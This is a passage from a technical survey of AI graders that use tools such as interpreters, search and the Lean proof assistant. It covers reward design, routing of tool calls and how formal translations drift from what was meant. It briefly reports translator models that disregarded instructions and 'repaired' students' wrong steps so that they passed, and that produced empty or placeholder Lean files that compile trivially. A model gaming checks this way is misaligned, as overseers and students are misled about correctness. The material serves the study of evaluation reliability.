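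However, recognising the subject isn't enough to estimate how much a tool will help. On hard arithmetic, the system used its tools in 99.7% of cases and still did worse than the strongest judge without tools. To decide whether to call the mathematics checker, it asked whether the text involves mathematics that may benefit from careful checking. The answer can be yes even when using the tool makes the judge less accurate.

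Findeis and colleagues also inspected 30 chat and safety cases in which the system had used a tool and picked the wrong answer. In 9, it had chosen the wrong tool. Some of these were dangerous requests for which the better answer was a refusal, but the system checked facts and picked the more accurate answer. In 18, the plain judge was also wrong, so the tools had not fixed an existing weakness. Six cases were in both groups, and the nine in neither group had various causes. Better routing could therefore have prevented only some of the failures.

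Finally, the researchers let GPT-4o use an interpreter and web search without the three steps. Agreement did not improve notably on any test. With the ArenaHard prompt, the model also often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

### Training a judge to use an interpreter

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* shows that an untrained judge can become much less accurate when it uses a tool. Xu and colleagues, who built TIR-Judge, tested Qwen3-8B on IFEval, whose instructions set requirements that a program can check, such as writing a letter in capitals. The judge scored two answers separately, and a pair counted as correct if the better answer got the higher score. Ties counted half. Qwen3-8B scored 57.4% without a tool and 34.0% with a Python interpreter, below the 50% that a judge would get by giving every answer the same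 score.

When Qwen3-8B saw both answers together, the interpreter raised its score slightly, from 58.4% to 60.8%. A tool's effect can therefore depend on the format of the verdict as well as on the subject. Xu and colleagues attribute the 23-point fall to the model's weak code generation. Syntax errors accounted for only about 5%, which seems too little to explain so large a fall, so the model probably also wrote programs that ran but checked the wrong thing, or misused their output.

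Training reversed the result. Four versions of TIR-Judge, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, scored between 77.8% and 83.0% when they scored answers singly. They learned by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many judgments and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The reward is

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 · [R_t = 1 and R_f = 1]),

where the square bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. R_c is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R_t is 1 if all the code runs without errors and the judge makes at most three calls. R_f is 1 if the output has the required format. On prompts about safety or general helpfulness, R_f also requires the judge to make no calls at all.

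The reward is therefore 0 for a wrong verdict, 0.1 for a correct verdict that breaks one of the conditions, and 1 for a correct verdict that meets them all. On a chat prompt, not calling a tool increases the reward for a correct verdict tenfold but doesn't change the reward for a wrong one.

The formula determines when calling a tool raises the judge's expected reward. Suppose that on a mathematics problem the judge would be right 80% of the time with the interpreter, and its code would run cleanly 95% of the time. If the two are independent and the format is right, the expected reward for calling is 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95), or about 0.76. Calling is then better if the judge would be right less than 76% of the time without the tool. The reward does not penalize up to three clean calls, however slow they are.

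On a chat or safety prompt, calling the tool earns a reward of at most 0.1, so a judge that is right more than 10% of the time without the tool has no incentive to call it. In effect, the designers built a fixed rule into the training against calling the tool on these prompts. The rule helps prevent mistakes like the fact checks on dangerous requests, but it also discourages useful calls, such as counting words when a chat prompt asks for exactly 200. When the judge is in use, the prompts aren't labelled by type, so it has to recognise the type itself.

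About 5,000 of the roughly 26,000 training examples came from the chat and safety data. When Xu and colleagues trained the judge only on chat or only on reasoning tasks, it did poorly on the other types. Some versions first learned from about 10,000 judgments by Gemini-2.5-Flash with code execution. The "Zero" versions instead learned from their own successful judgments between rounds of reinforcement learning. The researchers kept one successful judgment per prompt, preferring the shortest or the one with the fewest tool calls. Training the 8-billion-parameter Zero version cost about $690.

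Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data with code execution switched off, to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the training. The judge with the tool was consistently more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judge was slightly better on chat and safety.

Other systems have not gained as reliably. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares five judges that carry out explicit checks, some using tools and some using several cooperating models. On RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs with subtle errors, TIR-Judge scored 83.7% and the other four scored between 50.2% and 66.9%. Three judges that only reason in text scored between 70.4% and 73.9%. The systems use different underlying models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tools.

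On another benchmark, JudgeBench, the survey's table lists TIR-Judge at 66.7%, one point behind the best text-only judge. That figure matches the result for a 4-billion-parameter version that scores each answer separately. In the TIR-Judge paper, the 8-billion-parameter Zero version reached 72.0% when it was given both answers together.

### Graders built on models from 2026

Newer models use tools better, but not all of them benefit. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on recordings of people doing long computer tasks. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves following each one. The researchers then swapped the instructions within pairs to get recordings that look complete but don't match the instruction. In one, the person draws a pentagon instead of a triangle but follows every later step correctly.

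Each judge either received the whole recording at once or acted as an agent, using tools to open the screenshots and logs it chose. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on successful and on failed recordings, for the 528 hardest cases.

| Judge | Whole recording at once | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |
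| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% |

With tools, GPT-5.5's false accept rate fell from 19.3% to 10.0% and its false reject rate fell from 43.6% to 28.2%. Qwen's false accept rate also fell, from 38.5% to 34.6%, but its false reject rate rose from 6.2% to 24.7%. Someone who cared only about false accepts would still give Qwen the tools, even though its score was lower with them.

The two setups also differ in how they select screenshots and manage long inputs, so the tools may not explain the whole change. These tools retrieve evidence rather than calculate, so the results may not carry over to an interpreter that checks sums.

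In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 AI-written changes to the web framework Django. The models could read the code, run commands and write their own tests, so they decided how much to check. An effort setting controlled how much work they did overall. All the changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a review of the labels.

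At low effort, Opus accepted 67% of the wrong code changes, Sonnet 65% and Haiku 78%. At high effort, they accepted 45%, 49% and 51%. Opus at low effort accepted 18 changes without any written reasoning, and 6 of those were wrong. The researchers varied the effort setting and not the checks, so they don't attribute the improvement to the extra checks. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may check for something the original request didn't require. Without those 32, the evidence that high effort catches more wrong changes doesn't meet the study's standard for any of the three models. The lead author's group also makes a system that reviews code in this way.

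The rule for calls also applies to effort. Raising Opus from low to medium effort caught 11 more wrong changes, at about $0.41 each. Raising it from medium to high caught one more, for $2.30. Neither increase led Opus to reject more correct changes. If catching a wrong change is worth $1, it makes sense to raise effort to medium but not to high.

### Fixed rules, prompts and learned routing

A developer can set fixed rules for when to call a tool, prompt the model to decide, or train a model or a separate component to decide.

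Prompting requires the least preparation, but models often misjudge when to call a tool. Wu and colleagues had seven models describe people, places and other subjects from real chat logs, and let them choose whether to search the web. Another model scored the descriptions for factual accuracy from 0 to 1. The table shows the scores for three of the seven models and, in brackets, the share of questions on which each one searched.

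| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

None of the seven models did better when it chose whether to search than when it always searched. Mistral never searched, although searching would have helped it a lot. The last column probably overstates what good routing could achieve for GPT-5.5. The model's answers vary from run to run, so picking the better of two runs would raise its score even if searching were useless.

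Always searching wasn't ideal either. Searching made the description worse in 32% of the cases where GPT-OSS-120B already described the subject well, and improved it in 44% of the cases where the model did not.

Models also have trouble with simple tools. On word problems with large numbers, Llama 3.2 3B used a calculator for 97% of the problems and solved 2%. When the researchers kept only its first calls, capped at a fifth of the problems, it solved 14%. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), models called a tool they didn't need, or failed to call one they did, on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions. All these experiments tested models that answer questions, and error rates may differ for a grader, which judges someone else's answer.

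The models' internal activity contains better information about when they need a tool than their choices suggest. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained a simple classifier on this activity to predict, before the model writes anything, whether it needs a tool. Given one case that needs a tool and one that doesn't, the classifier ranks them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. Letting the classifier control tool calls removed 38% of them and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. At comparable accuracy, the best prompt removed only 4.2%.

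Such a classifier predicts e₀, not the gain. Wu and colleagues trained a similar one, which raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on the descriptions from 0.72 to 0.76, the same score as always searching, with 28% fewer searches. On the word problems with large numbers, the same method raised Mistral's use of the calculator from 5% to 43% of problems, and its score fell from 0.51 to 0.43. Predicting whether a call would help proved much harder, because that also depends on what the tool will return and how well the model will use it. Both methods also need access to the model's internal activity, which companies usually don't provide when they offer a model only as an online service.

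Reinforcement learning can improve both a grader's tool calls and its decisions about when to make them, as it did for TIR-Judge and for CoSineVerifier, which grades science answers. But it needs thousands of examples with known verdicts, and the reward may include a poor rule for when to call a tool.

Fixed rules work well when the type of task is known in advance and a tool clearly helps more with some types than others. In the TIR-Judge experiments, an interpreter raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's score on IFEval pairs from 75.0% to 84.0% but lowered its score on the general benchmark RewardBench from 93.4% to 90.1%. A rule that permits the interpreter only for requirements a program can check could keep most of the gain and avoid most of the loss. Findeis and colleagues also advise developers to restrict each tool to a narrow range of tasks where they are confident it helps.

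For a fixed marking scheme, such as the one for the sum of squares, a developer can require the interpreter for the function and forbid it for the explanation. A general-purpose grader can't rely on a complete list of such rules, but it can follow fixed rules for the common types of work and use a trained router for the rest, with a plain judge as the fallback. The developer has to measure the gains again after changing the model, because the same kind of tools that helped GPT-5.5 on the computer recordings made Qwen's verdicts worse.

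## Translating the question into a query

To call a tool, a grader has to write a query, and the tool responds only to the query as written. If the query differs in meaning from the question the grader has to settle, a correct answer from the tool can lead to a wrong verdict. This difference is drift. Drift is unlikely when a grader copies a student's sum into an interpreter, but much more likely when it turns an English sentence into a formal statement for a proof assistant, a task researchers call autoformalization.

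### Three Lean versions of one theorem

The extreme value theorem is a standard result in analysis: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its boundary points, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give three ways of writing the theorem in Lean. In words, they are:

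| Version | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A | K is compact and not empty, f is continuous on K | There is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K |
| B | K is compact, f is continuous on K | The same as in A |
| C | The same as in A | For every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) |

All three compile, but only A expresses the theorem. B is false because the empty set is compact and has no point where f could be largest. C is true but trivial, because x may depend on y, so one can always choose x = y. If a grader sends C to Lean, it will get a valid proof that doesn't show that f has a maximum.

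B is the closest to the English sentence, which omits the condition that the set is nonempty. Mathematicians supply that condition themselves, so a translator that follows the wording exactly can still get the theorem wrong.

Mohammad and Sheikh report that 19% of the formal statements from a leading translation model had drifted, but they describe the sample in several ways. One passage refers to a pilot study of 400 randomly chosen outputs and another to statements from graduate-level analysis. In the fullest account, two experts independently labelled 384 pairs, each made up of an English statement and a model's Lean version. Their agreement was good (κ = 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The paper gives a drift rate of 19.4% for these pairs, although no whole number out of 384 comes to 19.4%. It also doesn't name the translation model. The figure is best taken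 as roughly one statement in five for one system.

Compiling the statement is a poor test for drift. It caught 11.4% of the drifted statements in a separate set that Mohammad and Sheikh had altered by fixed rules. Searching briefly for a proof, and treating failure as a sign of drift, caught 41.2%.

### Which drift does which harm

Let S be the claim the grader has to judge and F the formal statement it sends to Lean. The grader may accept S if Lean proves F and F implies S. It may reject S if Lean disproves F and S implies F.

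Most theorems have the form "for every x, if H(x) then C(x)". Suppose the translator adds an assumption E, so that F becomes "for every x, if H(x) and E(x) then C(x)". F is now weaker than S because it covers fewer cases, so it can be true when S is false. A Lean proof of F then leads to a false accept. For example, if a student claims that every prime number is odd and the translator adds "greater than 2", Lean can prove the translated statement although the student's claim is false. Weakening the conclusion C has the same effect.

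Suppose the translator drops the assumption H. F becomes "for every x, C(x)", which is stronger than S. A proof of F is still a good reason to accept S, since whatever holds for every x also holds for those with H(x). But F can be false when S is true. In one of Mohammad and Sheikh's cases, the theorem is that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, and the translator left out "closed". The function 1/x on the open interval from 0 to 1 is then a counterexample to F. A grader that took it as a refutation of S would reject a standard theorem.

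| Change in translation | Relation | If Lean proves F | If Lean disproves F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added assumption or weaker conclusion | S implies F | S may still be false: risk of a false accept | S is false |
| Dropped assumption or stronger conclusion | F implies S | S is true | S may still be true: risk of a false reject |
| Different claim | Neither | S may still be false | S may still be true |

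The grader must also be able to see that F implies S without first proving S. In formal logic, any statement implies a true one, so version C of the extreme value theorem implies version A. But showing this takes a full proof of A, so a proof of C gives the grader no new reason to accept A. Mohammad and Sheikh's definition of faithfulness has this problem. It counts a translation as faithful if it is provably equivalent to what mathematicians would accept as the intended statement. Any two provable theorems are equivalent in this sense, so C would count as a faithful version of A. In practice, they stop each proof attempt after 30 seconds, which leaves many such equivalences unproved.

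If a translator drops the assumption H(x) from a claim of the form "for every x, if H(x) then C(x)", the resulting statement is stronger, and a proof of it also proves the original claim. Several papers nevertheless treat such a proof as worthless. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, list dropped assumptions among the changes after which a Lean proof does not establish the original claim. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, write that missing hypotheses leave a statement weaker than intended and easier to prove.

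Ammanamanchi and colleagues' own example shows this. In a textbook exercise, the student is given a linear map T on a finite-dimensional vector space V and has to find a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T (the vectors that T sends to zero) and that T maps onto its whole range. The Lean version doesn't require V to be finite-dimensional. The result holds in any dimension, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and a complement of the null space has both properties. A proof of the Lean version therefore also proves the exercise, although the paper describes the finite-dimensional condition as necessary.

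Mohammad and Sheikh's results also fit the derivation. Their short proof search failed on 62% of the statements with a dropped assumption, a higher rate than for any of the other three kinds of drift they tested. If dropping assumptions usually made statements easier to prove, the search should have failed less often.

The papers are right about conditions in two other positions, inside an existence claim and inside an assumption. The claim "The equation x² + 3x + 2 = 0 has a positive solution" is false, but dropping "positive" makes it true, which leads to a false accept. For the second position, suppose a theorem assumes that f(x) > 0 for every x > 0. If the translator drops "x > 0", the assumption requires f to be positive everywhere. Fewer functions satisfy this, so the theorem becomes weaker.

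### A translator that repairs the student's mistakes

Translation is more likely to change the meaning of a student's wrong step than of a correct one. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for a university linear algebra course. Students write proofs in ordinary mathematical language. One model translates each step into a Lean statement, another tries to prove it, and a third turns the result back into English. Experts reviewed all the steps from 23 study sessions and found that the system had unfaithfully translated 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) and 22 of the 117 incorrect ones (18.8%).

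In 12 cases the translator had repaired a student's small mistake, typically a missing transpose, the operation that turns a matrix's rows into columns. Without it, the student multiplies two matrices whose dimensions don't match. Lean tracks dimensions, so it can't express such a product even as a false claim. When the code failed to compile, the system returned the error message to the translator for another attempt, and the easiest fix was to restore the transpose. The translator did this despite the instruction in its prompt to preserve the student's meaning, even when wrong. Lean could then prove the repaired claim, and the student would see a green mark beside a wrong step.

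An average drift rate hides this problem. The system translated 3.5% of all 1,155 steps unfaithfully, but the rate was more than five times as high for the steps a grader most needs to catch.

For a step like the missing transpose, the failure to compile is evidence of a mistake, and the retry loop discards that evidence. A grader could instead stop after a few attempts and have the network compare the error message with the student's text. It shouldn't automatically mark the step wrong, because models also write faulty Lean for correct mathematics.

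In another case, the system passed a wrong step because it had classified the step as a repetition of a known fact. It doesn't verify such repetitions, so Lean never checked the claim.

LeanSide writes the Lean statement for each step before another component tries to prove it. This prevents one kind of repair, in which the system replaces a statement with an easier one after a proof fails.

### Files that compile without stating the theorem

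Translators also produce code that compiles because it contains too little. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, describes a system that translates the theorems of mathematical papers into Lean to check whether they are new. During development, five kinds of failure appeared in turn, each after Porto had guarded against the one before:

1. The file was empty. In the first run, all five translations were empty files, which compile without errors. Porto then required at least one real definition or theorem.
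2. A definition was a placeholder. One file defined a congruent number as simply `True`. Porto changed the prompt to forbid trivial definitions.
3. The definition was right, but the theorem was missing.
4. A supporting definition contained the placeholder "sorry". A check for this word works only if it covers every part of the file.
5. The theorem stated an equivalence, "P if and only if Q", but the file contained only one direction.

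The second failure shows how much a theorem's meaning depends on its definitions. A whole number is congruent if it is the area of a right triangle whose sides are whole numbers or fractions. The number 5 is congruent because a right triangle with sides 3/2, 20/3 and 41/6 has area 5. Fermat proved that 1 is not congruent. With the placeholder definition, Lean would accept a one-word proof that 1 is congruent, and the theorem would look normal.

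Porto also compared seven of the later translations with the original theorems by hand. Four were from papers that their authors had withdrawn as duplicates, and all of these were faithful. The other three were from the comparison papers, and none was faithful. Porto had chosen the translation model for its success on the same withdrawn papers, so the result for those papers is probably too favourable. The comparison papers also tended to have longer theorems.

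Similar faults occur in published benchmarks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, Lean certified a fault, for instance by finding a counterexample or showing that the assumptions contradict each other. ProverBench accounted for 208 of these. The counts are not an error rate, because a problem that appears in several versions can be counted several times and many warnings are false alarms.

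Many of the warnings concern Lean's rules for arithmetic. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and any number divided by 0 is 0. A translator that chooses natural numbers where the problem means integers can cause either kind of wrong verdict. For example, the true claim that a − b + b always equals a becomes false, since 2 − 3 + 3 is 3, and the false claim that a − b is never negative becomes true.

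The faults lowered some of the AI provers' scores and raised others. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems with certified faults and corrected the statements. Two provers had solved none of the faulty versions, which were unprovable, but solved 3 and 2 of the corrected ones. On another benchmark, ProofNet, the provers did worse on a version in which people had repaired statements that were too weak.

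Some faults were already in the English text. A ProverBench problem gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Substituting y = u + 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the left-hand side should be u + x√3. The Lean version keeps this mistake and omits the definition of u.

### FaithSieve and the first wrong step

Even a faithful translation of a theorem isn't enough to judge a student's proof of it. Suppose a student writes, "n is divisible by 6, so n is divisible by 4, so n is even." The first inference is wrong, since 6 is not divisible by 4, but the conclusion does follow from the premise. If a grader asks Lean to prove that every multiple of 6 is even, Lean will succeed and the grader will miss the mistake. In general, proving that a implies c does not show that a implies b or that b implies c.

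Wang and colleagues built FaithSieve, which takes a problem and a proof in numbered steps. It sends small parts of the proof to Lean and returns either "correct" or the number of the first wrong step.

First, a model splits each step into single inferences, following instructions not to correct anything. For each inference, it records what the student has established so far and what remains to be proved. In an audit of 50 proofs, this process preserved the first error in 43. The model then rates how suspicious each inference looks, from 0 to 1. The system picks the earliest inference rated above 0.6, along with up to six inferences before it.

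Next, the system turns each chosen inference into one or more local obligations, which are statements that must be true for the inference to be valid. For the student's first inference, the obligation is "if 6 divides n, then 4 divides n". The system must check any claim the student has just introduced before using it as an assumption.

A model then translates the obligation into Lean and revises the code until it compiles. A separate prompt compares the Lean statement with the obligation, scores how faithful it is, and lists the differences. If the score is too low, the translator tries again. Purely numerical claims go to the computer algebra library SymPy instead.

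Finally, if the inference seemed right, a model tries to prove the obligation. If the inference seemed wrong, the model looks for a counterexample or tries to prove the negation. In this case, n = 6 is a counterexample. If the model finds nothing within ten minutes, the result is inconclusive. The system reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If no step has such evidence against it, a model decides from all the results.

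One of the paper's cases shows how narrow the tool's answer can be. A student has derived 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concludes that a = 4/3. Lean proves that a is not 4/3, so the step is wrong. The paper's English explanation gives the correct value as 4/5, but adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. Lean could not detect this error because the formal statement mentions only 4/3.

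### The faithfulness score

FaithSieve computes the score as

faithfulness = √(premises × conclusion) × overall.

For the first factor, the model lists the assumptions of the original claim and rates how well the Lean version preserves each one, from 0 to 1. The premise score is the average of these ratings, and the conclusion score works the same way. The overall score is the average of five ratings: whether the Lean version checks the same inference, concerns the same objects, keeps the direction of the logic, keeps assumptions and conclusions in their places, and is a real mathematical statement rather than a trivial one.

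The extreme value theorem has three assumptions: K is compact, K is not empty, and f is continuous. Version B omits the assumption that K is not empty, so its premise score is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. If every other rating is 1, the faithfulness score is √0.67 × 1, or 0.82. The table compares version B with version C and with a version D that adds the assumption that f is increasing. The ratings for C and D are plausible applications of the paper's scale.

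| Version | Premises | Conclusion | Overall | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, drops "not empty" | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| C, swaps "for every" and "there is" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| D, adds "f is increasing" | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The score flags C but ranks D above B, although D is the more dangerous translation. D is much easier to prove than the theorem, because an increasing function is largest at the largest point of K. The premise score averages over the original assumptions only, so an added assumption lowers it only if the model marks down an original one. The formula therefore penalizes dropped assumptions, which mainly cause false rejects, more reliably than added ones, which cause false accepts.

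An audit of FaithSieve's check found a similar pattern. Two experts compared 135 Lean statements with the obligations they should express and judged 20 unfaithful. The check had accepted 13 of these, along with 105 of the 115 faithful ones. The 13 contained added or strengthened assumptions, weaker conclusions or trivial content, all of which can make a proof too easy. The check lowered the share of unfaithful statements only from 15% of the full set to 11% of those it accepted.

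### What FaithSieve's accuracy depends on

Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on proofs by GPT-4o in which mathematics PhD students had marked the first wrong step. Using GPT-5.4, FaithSieve gave exactly the right answer for 81.43% of 350 olympiad problems, compared with 72.29% when GPT-5.4 read each proof once without tools. On 200 university-level problems, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%.

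FaithSieve graded whole proofs better than GPT-5.4 alone mostly because it rejected fewer correct ones. On the olympiad problems, GPT-5.4 rejected 33 of the 153 correct proofs and FaithSieve rejected 14, while each accepted 8 of the 197 incorrect proofs. On the university problems, FaithSieve reduced false rejects from 22 to 9 of the 130 correct proofs, but false accepts rose from 4 to 6 of the 70 incorrect ones.

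To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed some of them and reran the later stages on the olympiad problems. The table shows how often each version gave exactly the right answer.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| Model reads the proof once, no tools | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Single inferences, checked only in English | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Faithfulness check loosened or switched off | 70.9% | 70.9% |
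| Whole steps instead of single inferences | 60.9% | 62.3% |

Without a strict faithfulness check, the system using GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 with no tools. Lean's proofs were valid, but some proved the wrong statements. The effect is larger than one would expect from a check that let through 13 of 20 unfaithful statements. But the audit was small, and this version of the system also relaxed a second threshold, on translation confidence.

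For the smaller Qwen model, most of the gain came from looking at one inference at a time, without any tool. For GPT-5.4, this alone added about one point, and the full system added nine.

FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per problem with GPT-5.4, 137 times as many as a single reading. The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain. On 200 problems from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Mistake, FaithSieve scored 61.0% with Qwen, while a panel of Qwen reviewers that used 24% more tokens but not Lean scored 52.0%.

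### Using Lean only to train the grader

Another way to deal with drift is to keep formal statements out of grading. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean only to label training data. A model writes a proof that pairs each English step with a Lean step, without feedback from Lean. Lean then checks the formal steps in order. The English steps before the first failure count as correct, and the rest as incorrect. A second model discards proofs that failed only because of faulty Lean syntax. The grader learns from the English steps and their labels, and its input never includes Lean.

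After training on Lean labels, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters labelled every step correctly 74.7% of the time on 200 held-out proofs. It scored 48.2% before training, and 60.3% when trained the same way on PRM800K, a large set of human labels. The 200 proofs came from the same process as the Lean training data, which may favour the Lean labels. On Hard2Verify, a separate benchmark, the model trained on Lean labels still scored higher than the one trained on human labels (72.8% to 63.1%), but it scored lower on ProcessBench, which has shorter solutions (74.9% to 83.0%).

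This grader sends no queries, so its queries can't drift. But the labels can be wrong when Lean rejects a formal step whose English counterpart is sound. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 review a sample without seeing the labels. It disagreed with 1 of 52 "correct" labels and found no error in 20 of 47 proofs labeled "incorrect". The researchers then removed four types of failure that mostly reflected problems with the Lean code. In the two largest types they kept, Claude still judged 26 of 60 rejected steps sound. A grader that learns from such labels may become too strict.

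FaithSieve and LeanPRM used different proofs and models, so their scores aren't directly comparable. LeanPRM's grader is much cheaper to run, but it provides only its reasoning in English. When FaithSieve rejects a step based on a formal refutation, a reader can inspect the Lean statement and its proof.

### Wrong tests and wrong arguments

Test suites also translate a requirement. A suite that leaves out cases is weaker than the requirement, and one that checks for something extra is stronger, so it can fail correct programs. For example, a test of the function that removes repeats from a list might check that the original list is unchanged. If the task never mentioned this, a function that modifies the list and returns the right result would fail unfairly.

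Drift can also affect the arguments of a call, such as a file name or a date. A grader may run a good test suite on `solution.py` when the student's final version is in `solution_v2.py`. The results are then correct for `solution.py` but don't show whether the final version works.

Having another model check the arguments can introduce new errors. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, tested models that judge whether the arguments of a proposed tool call are right. In one case, an agent booking a car correctly used a vehicle ID from an earlier search. The ID appeared nearly 3,000 characters into the search result, but the four judges saw only the first 1,000, and all of them rejected it.

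The researchers then built 257 cases in which the source text containing the right value was either visible to the judge or cut off, while a wrong value was always visible. They measured how often a judge scored the right value above the wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. With the source visible, the four judges reached 92% to almost 100%. With it cut off, they fell to between 40% and 49%, tending to score the visible wrong value higher.

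Extra evidence can also mislead the judges if someone selects it to match the proposed value. On another benchmark, the researchers showed the judges 59 wrong values along with passages from the history containing those values. Three of the four judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of the wrong values, while the largest judge accepted only 2.

### Who checks the translation?

Lean can compare two formal statements, but it can't compare a formal statement with an English one. A model or a person has to do that, and either can be wrong. A second model that checks the comparison can also be wrong, and so can a third that checks the second. A formal proof therefore seems unable to make a verdict on informal work more certain than a neural or human judgment.

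Part of the reply is that there is much less to judge, because someone only has to check the statement and its definitions, as with the VP ≠ VNP proofs. For a fixed requirement, a person can write and review the formal statement once, before students submit any work, so the translator can't adapt it to a particular student's mistake. This doesn't work for the steps of a student's proof, since each step needs a new statement.

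The regress also ends with the people who set the question, because whether a translation is faithful depends on what they meant. If a teacher's wording leaves it unclear whether K may be empty, only the teacher can settle it. Mohammad and Sheikh define faithfulness by what competent mathematicians would accept, so they treat expert judgment as the standard for faithfulness as well as a way of checking it.

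People still misread formal statements, so it matters how a system presents them. LeanSide shows students an English version of each Lean statement, written by a model that hasn't seen the student's text and so can't simply repeat it. None of the students knew enough Lean to write a proof, but they agreed with experts on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones. In three cases they missed an unfaithful translation, usually because the system had marked the step green and they were looking at the steps with error messages. Porto argues that no automatic test can replace human review, because the question is whether two texts mean the same thing.

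A second model can help if it works independently. Ma and colleagues had a model read the full history and write down the expected value of each argument without seeing the proposed one. With this reference, the four judges scored the right value higher in at least 98% of comparisons, even when the source of that value was cut off. A grader could similarly ask a second model to write its own Lean version of a claim, then have Lean test whether the two versions are equivalent. Both models may still misread the English in the same way.

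Tools can also expose bad translations by testing their consequences. In Mohammad and Sheikh's method, a model writes consequences that the English claim should or shouldn't have, and Lean checks whether they follow from the formal version. For the theorem about closed intervals, the faulty version implies that 1/x is uniformly continuous between 0 and 1, which is false. At a false alarm rate of 3%, the method caught 89.6% of the artificially altered statements, while a language model that compared the two texts caught 63.3%. The method also agreed better with the experts than the language model did on the 384 real translations (κ = 0.77 against 0.58).

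The method still relies on a model to choose the consequences and translate them. One case it missed concerns homomorphisms, maps that respect the operation of an algebraic structure. A group homomorphism that sends only the identity to the identity never sends two different elements to the same element. The Lean version replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses. The monoid version is false, though Mohammad and Sheikh call the change a difference of convention. For example, adding the two numbers in a pair of natural numbers is a homomorphism that sends only (0, 0) to 0, yet it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1.

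An unexpectedly easy proof is another warning sign. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, an AI prover, found a trivial proof of the formal statement of problem 124 in a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody had noticed until then that the statement was weaker than Erdős had intended.

Language models are more useful for selecting statements to review than for approving them. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for faults in 92 problems with known labels, it found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were right, so a person would have to check about four warnings to find one real fault.

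Reviewers can save time by choosing what to check based on Lean's result. After a proof, they should look for added assumptions, weaker conclusions and empty definitions, because these cause false accepts. After a counterexample, they should look for dropped assumptions and check whether the example satisfies every condition in the original question.

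## Checking a tool that may itself be wrong

Cook defines an oracle as a set of strings, so its answers cannot be wrong. A real tool is a program that may have bugs, and a bug can lead to a wrong verdict even when the grader translates the question perfectly. Developers can reduce this risk by making the verdict depend on as little software as possible and having the grader check the tool's answers, sometimes with further queries to the same tool.

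### What has to work for a verdict to be right

The trusted base of a verdict is everything that must work correctly for the verdict to be right. It always includes the work the network does itself, such as translating the question, and it grows with each tool used.

| Tool | What it adds to the trusted base |
|---|---|
| Code interpreter | The interpreter, the libraries a program imports, the sandbox, the operating system and the processor |
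| Test suite | All of the above, the stored expected outputs, and the harness (the program that runs the tests and compares the outputs) |
| Computer algebra system | The simplification rules, the code for very large numbers, and the software and hardware underneath |
| Proof assistant | The kernel, the axioms, the build that determines which files the kernel checks, and the compiler and runtime that the kernel depends on |

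Graded code runs inside the tool, so the isolation that stops it from changing the tool or the results is part of the trusted base.

Most computer algebra systems have no small core that checks the rest, so a fault almost anywhere can change an answer. In 2014, Durán, Pérez and Varona reported that Mathematica computed wrong determinants for matrices of very large integers, and returned different values when they evaluated the same determinant twice. A grader could have caught that fault by repeating the query, but most faults produce the same wrong answer every time.

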